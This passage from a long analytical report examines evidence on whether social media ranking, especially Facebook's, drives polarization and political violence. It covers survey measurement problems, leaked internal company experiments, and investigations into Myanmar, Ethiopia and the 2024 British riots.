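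In the United States, the exercise had no clear effect even on warmth. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may now be too high for an experiment to reduce, but says this does not make polarization harmless. The megastudy counts against his explanation, because its treatments did reduce partisan dislike among Americans. More recently, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) again reported no significant effect on support for partisan violence.

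### How many Americans support political violence

These experiments rely on survey questions about violence, and political scientists disagree about what the answers mean. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier surveys put support at between 8% and 40%, with a median of 18.5%. The median in the paper's own four experiments, with 4,904 people, was 2.9%.

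They blame part of the difference on inattentive respondents. A widely used question asks how far it is justified for the respondent's own party to use violence for its political goals. There are five possible answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers count all but "not at all" as support. Someone who picks an answer at random therefore has an 80% chance of appearing to support violence. If a share $d$ of respondents answer at random and a share $s$ of the others really do support violence, the survey will find

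$$\text{measured support}=(1-d)\,s+0.8\,d$$

In one of the experiments, 31% of participants could not name the state where the incident they had just read about took place. If all of them answered at random and nobody supported violence, measured support would be 24.8%. That is more than the 18.5% Westwood and colleagues set out to explain, so some of the people who fail such a test must be giving real answers. By the same calculation, random answers from about 20% of respondents would raise measured support from 2.9% to 18.5%.

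The other problem is that "violence" can mean anything from a shove at a protest to murder. Westwood and colleagues instead described specific crimes and offered answer options that made careless respondents less likely to be counted as supporters. Nearly everyone wanted the suspect to face criminal charges. Even under generous assumptions about inattentive respondents, support was at most 6.86%.

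Asking about particular crimes also has a drawback, because it can miss support for violence in other circumstances. Someone who condemns an assault in a news story might still support violence after a stolen election.

Inattention also distorts research on causes. A person who clicks at random tends to score high on every rare attitude at once, which makes those attitudes look related. Westwood and colleagues found that disengaged respondents inflated the links between support for violence and its supposed causes by a factor of four. But in randomized experiments, careless answers make a real effect look smaller, because the treatment doesn't change them.

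Newer surveys still give very different figures. In a large national survey, 32.8% of Americans in 2022 and 25.3% in 2023 thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one political objective, according to *Life events and change in support for political violence*. The survey asks about 17 objectives (Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*), and anyone who answers "yes" for even one counts as a supporter. If 1% of the answers to each question were mistaken, and the mistakes were independent, about 16% of people ($1-0.99^{17}$) would count as supporters by accident.

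In November 2025, a poll reported by Politico found that 24% of people thought violence was sometimes justified. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (Ohio State University's IDEA, 2025) describes a survey by Ryan Kennedy that used AI to ask people what they meant. Kennedy wrote in TribLive that almost 15% said violence could sometimes be justified, but many were thinking of cases such as the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Only about 3% had the present-day United States in mind, which is close to the estimate by Westwood and colleagues.

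Even if only 3% of American adults supported political violence, that would be several million people, but Westwood and colleagues cite a count of 48 incidents in 2019. Almost everyone who supports violence therefore never commits any, so a change in support need not produce a similar change in attacks. Attacks can also happen without wide support. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in 2025, and there was an attack at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in 2026. In a January 2026 poll, 67% of Americans said violence was becoming more of a problem in politics, but More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States* reports that strong majorities consistently reject political violence.

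### Trends across countries and age groups

If social media were a major cause of affective polarization, polarization should have risen wherever social media spread. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) combined 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies to check this. In the United States, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, on a 100-point scale. The table shows the estimated change in this gap per decade.

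| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
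| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarization fell in six of the 12 countries, although the internet spread in all of them. Polarization increased significantly more in countries where political elites moved further apart, but not in countries where online news grew faster.

In every country studied except Switzerland, polarization rose faster, or fell more slowly, after 2000 than before. We would expect this if the internet had pushed polarization up everywhere while other forces pulled it down in some places. But any other change common to these countries since 2000 could also explain it, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. Many of the estimates rest on only three to five surveys, and the change in trend is significant at the 5% level only in the United States and Sweden.

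With 12 countries, a rank correlation must be about 0.59 or higher to be significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect of online news. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw firm conclusions about causes from so few countries.

The same economists, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), also compared age groups within the United States in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*. They combined eight measures of polarization into an index, which rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people used the internet and social media least. The comparison covers 1996 to 2016, according to Brown University (2017).

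This is strong evidence against the idea that people's own internet use was the main cause, but weaker evidence against an effect on society as a whole. The researchers acknowledge in a research brief for the Cato Institute that polarized young people may influence older relatives, or push politicians and news outlets towards more extreme positions. They think these spillovers would have to be quite large, relative to the direct effect, for the internet to be the main cause. Something else, such as cable television, could also have polarized older people and hidden an effect of the internet on the young.

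Neither comparison isolates the effect of ranking. Online news includes newspapers' own websites, and few or no ranked feeds existed for most of the years from 1996 to 2016.

National trends in polarization are an even poorer guide to violence. Of the 12 countries, Germany had the steepest fall in affective polarization, yet it had thousands of attacks on refugees in 2015 and 2016. The attackers were hostile to refugees, and survey questions about political parties do not measure that hostility.

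### What an average can hide

Westwood's team found no evidence that partisan animosity drives support for violence "as a mass phenomenon", according to UC Santa Barbara. Because the finding is about mass support, it is compatible with Müller and Schwarz's view that social media may lead only a few people to violence. If they are right, an average is the wrong measure because it can hide an effect on a few people.

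A small rise in everyone's hostility could greatly increase the number of extremely hostile people. Suppose that hostility follows a normal distribution and that the most hostile 1 person in 100,000 commits an attack. If everyone became more hostile by 0.1 standard deviations, or about two points on the megastudy's scale of dislike, the number of people above the original threshold for committing an attack would rise by 56%.

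The effect could also be confined to a few people. If a feed made 1 user in 1,000 more supportive of violence by 50 points and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by only 0.05 points. Given how much answers varied in the megastudy, a trial would need about 2.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Some evidence fits this view. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* reports, from a national survey, that support for political violence and willingness to engage in it are most common at the political extremes. It also reports that most people who endorse violence are unwilling to take part. In Germany, attacks appeared to fall after the NetzDG law, although attitudes to refugees did not improve.

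But the 56% figure assumes that dislike drives attackers, and the megastudy suggests that support for violence has largely different causes. The example of 1 user in 1,000 shows only that trials could miss such an effect, not that it exists. Showing that it exists would require studies that count attacks, and no such study has varied the ranking.

A trial could instead recruit only people who already support violence, but a survey is a bad way to find them. If true support is 2.9% and careless answers raise the measured figure to 18.5%, about seven in eight apparent supporters would have clicked at random. The Nigerian trial on X avoided this problem by selecting users based on what they had already posted or shared.

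## Company research that was leaked or disclosed in court

Platforms can run far larger trials than any academic study. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off nearly all feed ranking for 0.05% of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook had about two billion users, so the test probably covered around a million people, more than 40 times as many as the academic test of its ranking in 2020. Outsiders know about the test because Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, leaked internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the number of leaked documents at more than 1,300.

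Lawsuits over children's mental health have since made more company research public. The documents contain good evidence that Facebook's ranking changed what people saw and weaker evidence that it changed what politicians posted. No disclosed study appears to have measured an effect on violence.

### What a company can measure

A platform doesn't have to recruit volunteers, and it automatically records behaviour such as how often people report comments. With a million people in the treated group and many more in the control group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.003 standard deviations in such a measure. A study of 23,000 people in two equal groups would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.04 standard deviations.

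The company also has a full record of which posts each user saw and in what order, and it can keep a holdout group for years to look for slow effects. Facebook switched off safety measures for one group of users as a comparison. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that these users saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and "sexual/shocking" content. But a platform needs surveys to learn about attitudes, and its logs do not show who attacks someone offline.

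*More on experimental equilibrium effects* (squidgetx, 2023) argues that even a very large test misses how earlier ranking affected what everyone posts. Ranking may also have shaped whom people added as friends. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking gives users little reason to avoid adding weak friends, because they rarely see posts from friends who don't interest them. If so, switching ranking off fills the feed with posts from people the user would never have added without it. That may be one reason users in the February 2018 test had a worse experience, although Facebook made more money. The employee didn't report a measurement of ranking's effect on friendships, and some colleagues disagreed with the argument.

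### The 64% of joins to extremist groups

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups she examined. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quotes her conclusion that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of those joins came from the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

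The 64% is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through a recommendation. Some of those people would have joined anyway, and the number of joins that recommendations caused depends on how many.

| Share of the 640 who would have joined anyway | Joins without recommendations | Joins caused by recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 640 (64%) |
| Half | 680 | 320 (32%) |
| Three-quarters | 840 | 160 (16%) |

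The true figure could also be above 64%. Suppose none of the 640 people who joined through a recommendation would have joined otherwise, and 100 of the other 360 joined because one of those 640 invited them. Recommendations would then have caused 740 of the 1,000 joins, or 74%. Facebook could have estimated the effect by hiding group recommendations from a random set of users and comparing how many extremist groups they and other users joined.

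Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report how Lee defined extremism, how many people joined, or what share of joins to ordinary groups came from recommendations. If that share was also 64% for gardening groups, the tools were promoting groups in general, not favouring extremist ones. The finding also concerns group recommendations, not the order of posts in the feed.

A Facebook spokeswoman told the two reporters that the company had "learned a lot since 2016" and had built a strong team to limit harmful content. Facebook also said it had fixed the recommendation problems, according to a later Wall Street Journal story quoted by Election Law Blog. But Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) describes an internal presentation from August 2020 about the 100 most active American groups on politics and related issues. In 70 of them, hate, misinformation and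 other violations were so common that Facebook's systems were not supposed to recommend the groups.

### The 2018 change to the feed

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that the company gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or other reshare 30. Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve well-being by getting people to interact more with friends and family. Internal memos show that the company was worried about falling numbers of comments and original posts.

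Company tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. These results are about how much people used Facebook, while the evidence about political hostility comes mainly from conversations with parties and publishers.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for shifting its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on their opponents got the most engagement. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He pointed to a post about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many arguing about race.

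These accounts describe an effect that trials on individual readers miss. But the 80% is the party team's estimate, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its tone. BuzzFeed also had a commercial interest, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. A better test would count each party's negative posts before and after the change and compare them with its statements elsewhere, such as press releases.

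Counts from Facebook alone can mislead about the effects of its ranking. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, but the clashes could have caused this rise however Facebook ranked posts. In the United States, shares of posts by local Republican parties doubled relative to those by local Democratic parties in early 2019. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the researchers suspected the ranking but found it difficult to know the cause.

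Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook started polarization, but it does not address the parties' complaint that the new ranking rewarded attacks.

### Tests on reshares and angry reactions

The strongest internal evidence concerns particular parts of the ranking formula. One, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. A post could therefore rank highly in a user's feed partly because of how others were likely to react.

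| Change | Reported result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Less false content in early tests | Size of the effect and of the groups |
| Limiting long chains of reshares | 25% less political misinformation in links, and half as many photos containing it | A data scientist's projection, not the result of a launch |
| Cutting the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero | Less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no change in activity | Size of the effect, and a separate test of this one change |

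Hagey and Horwitz report the first result, Michigan Public the second, and Merrill and Oremus the third. Facebook routinely tests changes on random groups of users, but none of these press accounts describes how the company assigned users to groups or gives a margin of error.

Facebook removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, when staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not want to launch the change if it substantially reduced MSI. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Facebook used the limit on long reshare chains only in rare cases because, Stone said, the limit also reduces "completely benign speech".

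The angry reaction became famous because Facebook once gave it five times the weight of a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the same weight applied to all five new reactions, including "love". Users also clicked "angry" far less often, 429 million times a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". At the original weights, angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points a week, less than 2% of the combined points from those three. They could still matter for individual posts, because they were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts.

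Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. At the same time, it raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting one-character comments, so the improvement may not have come from the change to the angry reaction alone.

Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist at the company discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with that score would still have 500 million after the demotion, so it would stay at the top of the feed.

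Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* is one of the few leaked documents that set out a randomized design. Staff planned to assign 3% of users in most of the countries at highest risk of violence to one of three treatments, and another 1% to a control group, for a month. The treatments slowed fast-moving reshares, demoted posts that had passed through at least two reshares, or removed downstream MSI for all posts. Staff planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content" and use of Facebook, but not attitudes or violence. The document gives no results. One employee pointed out that the earlier evidence linking long reshare chains to harmful posts came only from the United States.

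None of these results shows whether seeing less harmful material changed anyone's attitudes or behaviour.

### Test accounts and employees' opinions

In 2019 a Facebook employee created an account for "Carol Smith", an invented 41-year-old conservative mother in the American South. The account followed Fox News, Donald Trump and other mainstream conservative pages. Within two days Facebook was recommending more partisan groups, and within a week it suggested a page promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory.

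In February 2019 another employee set up an account in India and followed only what Facebook recommended. The Associated Press (AP) reported in 2021 that the account's feed filled with nationalist content, misinformation and violent images within three weeks. During those weeks a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian security personnel in Kashmir, which would have filled many feeds with anger however Facebook ranked posts. Facebook told the AP that the test had led to deeper analysis and improvements in its recommendations.

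These tests show that the system could recommend such material, but not how often it did so or how many real users accepted the recommendations. Few users follow every recommendation. Facebook later stopped recommending political groups, and Stone said in 2021 that this policy was still in place.

Some of the most quoted lines in the documents are conclusions without a reported method. A 2018 slide reads, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Horwitz and Seetharaman present this as the view of a Facebook team and don't describe an experiment behind it.

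Staff were also concerned about how much very active users influenced ranking. Someone who interacts with 1,500 posts gives the ranking system 100 times as many signals as someone who interacts with 15, and Facebook found that its most active accounts were far more partisan than average. A proposal called "Sparing Sharing" would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts favoured. Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%, according to people briefed on the decision. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, said he had worried about its effect on publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followers. The decision's effect on polarization remains unknown.

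### "Stop the Steal" and the emergency measures

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook demoted posts that seemed likely to incite violence, limited invitations to groups and tried to stop recommending political groups. The first "Stop the Steal" group still gained more than 360,000 members before Facebook banned it on November 5, two days after the vote. Successor groups also grew quickly, with 0.3% of members sending 30% of the invitations. Groups like these can evidently grow fast through invitations, which is another reason to think that some people who joined German groups through recommendations might have joined anyway.

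Facebook rolled back as many as 22 emergency measures after the election, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Haugen said it did so "to prioritize growth over safety". In Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*, a Facebook official replied that the company had used specific metrics to decide and had switched the measures off gradually. Fortune (2021) reports that Facebook did not use its strongest measures until the violence at the Capitol had begun. Stone said the measures Facebook needed had stayed in place well into February, and that the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible.

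An internal task force later reviewed what had happened. In the passage quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, the task force wrote that the movements that denied the election result had "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". Michigan Public instead reports those words as Facebook's acknowledgment of its own role. The review looked back at one event and had no comparison group, so it can identify missed warnings but cannot show whether the attack would have happened if the measures had stayed on.

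### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed its own deactivation experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. School districts suing the company describe it in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to measure polarization, news consumption, well-being and daily social interactions. In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta then stopped the project and did not publish the results.

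Stone said the method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). He said the problem was "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better simply because they have left it. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome these effects, and that it could not.

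Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether people's perceptions could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that burying bad results would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

People who leave Facebook know they have left, so their expectations can influence how they say they feel. These expectation effects are a problem for every deactivation experiment that asks people how they feel, yet Meta went ahead with the academic one in autumn 2020. Researchers can partly test for them by asking people beforehand what they expect and checking whether only those who expect to feel better do so. The plaintiffs' account of the pilot gives no sample size, effect size or margin of error, so we can't judge how strong the evidence was.

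The quoted pilot findings also don't include polarization, although Meta had planned to measure it. Like other deactivation experiments, the study could not have isolated the effect of ranking even if Meta had completed it.

### TikTok, YouTube and X

The same brief describes TikTok's tests of tools to help minors limit their screen time. Weekly updates on screen time had no effect on daily users, retention or time spent in the app. In another test, TikTok treated time spent as a "guardrail metric", a measure that a change should not worsen. The plaintiffs conclude that TikTok accepted safety features only if they did not reduce engagement. The results also suggest that the tools did little to reduce use, presumably their purpose. Insurance Journal reports that TikTok did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and says the allegations against companies other than Meta are generally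 less detailed.

YouTube is also a defendant. X is not among the companies listed in the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so the school districts' case has not led to the disclosure of X's internal research in the same way.

Even lawsuits against the companies may not bring out their research on ranking and polarization. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed 29 states to take their claims against Meta to trial. But she had already limited their claims about harmful design to filters that alter people's appearance, features that restrict time on the platform, and multiple accounts. She did so under Section 230, a law that shields platforms from many claims about their users' posts. Her ruling found that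 a jury could reasonably side with the states on the disputed facts, but did not find that they had proved harm.

Testimony has also focused on time and attention. In August 2026, a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, that the company had refused to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of its core metrics (Stanciuc 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it*). Meta says its safety measures for teenagers are effective.

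### Damaging leaks and flattering publications

Suppose a company runs 200 tests of changes that have no real effect on hostility. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will appear to increase it and about five to reduce it. A leaker could release genuine documents showing only the apparent increases, and the press office could publish equally genuine documents showing only the apparent reductions.

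Facebook had teams whose job was to find problems, and reporters chose the most striking of the documents Haugen leaked. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) notes that press coverage of 19 leaked studies on teenagers was not comprehensive. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose what helps their case, and Stone accused them of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". Some of the leaked evidence does favor Facebook, though. The February 2018 test suggested that people had a better experience with ranking on, and that ranking cost the company money.

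Companies, by contrast, favor releasing research that makes them look better. Meta kept Mercury private but supported the publication of the 2020 election studies, most of which found no effect on attitudes. One of the latest, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reports an experiment that cut people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effect on its preregistered outcomes. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that technology companies may use the study to exonerate themselves.

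Preregistration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result, so these studies deserve more weight than an internal slide with no reported method. But a company can still choose the questions. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta did not let the academics test interventions that would add something new to the platform.

Leaks may also change what employees write down. In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers in a study abbreviated as MYST. One employee objected to the acronym because it would make things "sound more interesting when/if it leaks".

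## Investigations and lawsuits after mass violence

No disclosed company study appears to have measured violence, so people who blame ranking for mass killing rely mainly on investigations and lawsuits. Investigators have shown that people used Facebook to spread hatred before and during the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, but they haven't estimated how many lives a different feed would have saved. No court in the main lawsuits over killings has found that a platform's ranking caused a death.

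### Arguing from a single case

An investigator studying one massacre has no control group. The usual method, which political scientists call process tracing, is to reconstruct the sequence of events and look for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should count:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

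Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that ranking made the violence much worse and that it made little difference, then finds that Facebook was full of hateful posts before the killing. Such posts would be very likely if ranking made the violence much worse (say 95%), but also if it made little difference (say 80%), because an army planning a massacre has reasons to publish propaganda. The finding therefore raises the probability that ranking made the violence much worse only from 50% to 54%.

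Suppose the investigator instead finds records showing that the feed had sent many of the attackers calls for violence from accounts they did not follow. If the chance of finding such records is 40% under $A$ and 5% under $B$, the probability of $A$ rises to 89%. These numbers are invented. Most public evidence about atrocities is of the first kind, and companies hold the records that could provide the second.

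### Three reports on Myanmar

In August 2017, after an armed group called ARSA attacked security posts in Myanmar's Rakhine State, the army began "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide.

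The mission wrote that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It did not conclude that Facebook had caused the violence, but called for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts had led to it. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in individual countries.

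The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, made a stronger statement when he presented interim findings in March 2018. According to Time, he spoke of social media's "determining role" in the conflict. The mission's written report later that year called the role "significant".

Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) points out that the mission also used Facebook posts as evidence of the army's intent. In one post, the commander-in-chief described the "Bengali problem", his term for the Rohingya, as an "unfinished job". The mission considered other explanations of the army's intent and rejected them as unreasonable. The post is good evidence that the commander wanted the Rohingya gone, but he could have wanted that without any influence from Facebook.

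Facebook commissioned a separate assessment from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, and let it control the text. For the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR said its work was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission, and that the relationship between Facebook posts and offline harm was "not fully understood".

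Amnesty International published *The Social Atrocity* in 2022 in response to the mission's call for an examination. Amnesty concluded that Meta's algorithms had "proactively amplified" posts inciting violence against the Rohingya, and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered. Of the three reports, this one makes by far the strongest claim about ranking.

| Report | Hateful content | Moderation | Ranking |
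|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission | People used Facebook to spread hate | Slow and ineffective | No finding in the main report |
| BSR | A minority of users tried to incite violence | Rules mostly adequate, but enforcement fell short | Notes that the feed is ranked and recommends research on how hate speech spreads |
| Amnesty International | Posts incited violence and discrimination | Meta failed to act on what it knew or should have known | Algorithms promoted anti-Rohingya posts and raised the risk of mass violence |

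BSR and Amnesty disagree about whether the spread of a post counts as Meta's action or its users'. Under the UN's principles for business, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or only be linked to it through its products. BSR put Meta in the last category because users wrote the posts. Amnesty treats the ranking as Meta's own conduct, so it considers Meta a contributor that is obliged to compensate survivors.

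Amnesty International has the better argument in principle, since Facebook chose the ranking formula. But how much the ranking contributed depends on how many more people saw the posts because of it, which neither organization could measure. According to a leaked document that Amnesty cites, a video of Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, got over 70% of its views from Facebook suggesting it to people who had watched something else. Like the 64% figure for joins to extremist groups in Germany, this doesn't show how many people would have watched the video anyway.

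### Facebook's reply on Myanmar

Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" in Myanmar, Global Voices reported. It partly blamed technical problems with displaying Burmese text, and said users rarely reported bad posts. After BSR's assessment, Facebook wrote in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

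Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) notes that news outlets took this as an admission that Facebook had contributed to the atrocities, but argues that BSR's text gives a different picture. BSR had written that Facebook's own actions did not cause or contribute to such risks. In both of its admissions, Facebook was referring to moderation and did not say that its ranking promoted hatred.

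By November 2018 Facebook had hired 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before anyone reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. That percentage leaves out any hate speech that Facebook missed and nobody reported. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* assessed 232 Facebook posts and found that hate speech serious enough to restrict under international law persisted there.

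### Whether the army needed Facebook

Myanmar's army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Its policy of burning villages to deprive rebels of support dates from the 1960s. Two of the divisions involved in the 2017 violence reported directly to the army's deputy commander-in-chief. Given this history and chain of command, the army would probably have attacked the Rohingya even without Facebook.

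Without Facebook, the army's operation against the Rohingya might have been smaller or met more opposition within Myanmar. Rakhine civilians looted, burned and sometimes killed alongside the soldiers, and any effect of online hatred on ordinary people's violence should be easiest to see among them. But the UN mission concluded that the army must have organized these civilians, because groups across three townships had such similar equipment and tasks. What they read on Facebook may have made some of them more willing to join, but the mission's report does not establish how many.

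The army also used Facebook. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined posts from 43 pages between July and December 2017, starting 55 days before the ARSA attacks, to establish the military's role in spreading hatred. Meta removed all the pages in August 2018. An army campaign makes the posts easier to explain without ranking, since people who followed the pages would have seen the posts in a chronological feed too. Ranking could have spread the posts further, but the posts alone aren't enough to determine how far.

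No published study appears to have estimated the effect of Facebook's spread on violence in Myanmar. Cheap mobile internet reached different parts of the country at different times after 2014, so researchers could compare townships before and after it arrived. This comparison would be unreliable for the worst violence of 2017, because it took place in just three townships. Many of the soldiers also came from bases elsewhere, so local Facebook use would be a poor measure of what the attackers had seen. A study of smaller riots, which local civilians led, would be more likely to succeed.

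### Ethiopia

The war in northern Ethiopia began in the Tigray region and lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. The case against Facebook centres on the 2021 killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. According to his son, Abrham Meareg, and Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case* (2025), attackers murdered him after Facebook posts threatened him and revealed where he lived. Abrham Meareg is suing Meta together with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization.

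This sequence is much easier to trace than the causes of a war, because the posts concerned one man and his address. If the killers used a post to find him, the content contributed to his death. If Facebook had received a report about the post and could have removed it in time, slow moderation contributed too. Blaming the ranking also requires evidence that the killers, or someone who told them, saw the post because the algorithm promoted it. If they already followed the page that published it, a newest-first feed would probably have shown it to them as well.

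The plaintiffs allege more broadly that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts throughout the war, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). Meta has said that hate speech and incitement break its rules and that it invests heavily in finding and removing them.

The war is weak evidence for the broader allegation. Tigray had almost no internet access for most of the war, yet some of the worst massacres happened there. Much of the killing therefore took place where local people could not have been using Facebook to organize it. Facebook may still have contributed, because soldiers from elsewhere could have seen hateful posts before they arrived.

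### The 2024 riots in Britain

On July 29, 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northwest England. Social media users falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. The next day a crowd attacked police outside a mosque in the town, and riots spread to other places, including hotels housing asylum seekers.

The order of events supports the view that the rumour helped start the violence, since the first crowd targeted a mosque even though no true information about the attacker pointed to one. It is less clear that the rumour kept the riots going. On August 1 a judge allowed the media to name the suspect, who was born in Cardiff, but some of the worst riots came that weekend. By then people either did not believe the correction or had other reasons to riot.

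Rioters and their supporters also used Telegram, where channels show messages in chronological order. One widely shared list of targets for August 7 drew large crowds of counter-protesters and little of the violence people had feared. A parliamentary committee later blamed recommendation algorithms for helping to spread false and harmful posts. Algorithms could plausibly have helped spread the first day's rumour, but shares, group chats and news coverage could also have spread it, and nobody has compared the riots with what would have happened under a different ranking.

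### What a plaintiff has to prove

Courts usually divide causation into factual and proximate cause. A defendant's conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it, which is the same counterfactual test that researchers use. It is a proximate cause if the harm was also a reasonably foreseeable result. Someone else's decision to commit a crime can prevent the defendant's conduct from counting as a proximate cause.

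In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that factual causation is more likely than not. Statistical evidence can fall short of this even when it shows a real effect. If a platform multiplies the number of attacks by $r$ and prevents none, the chance that it caused a randomly chosen attack is

$$\frac{r-1}{r}$$

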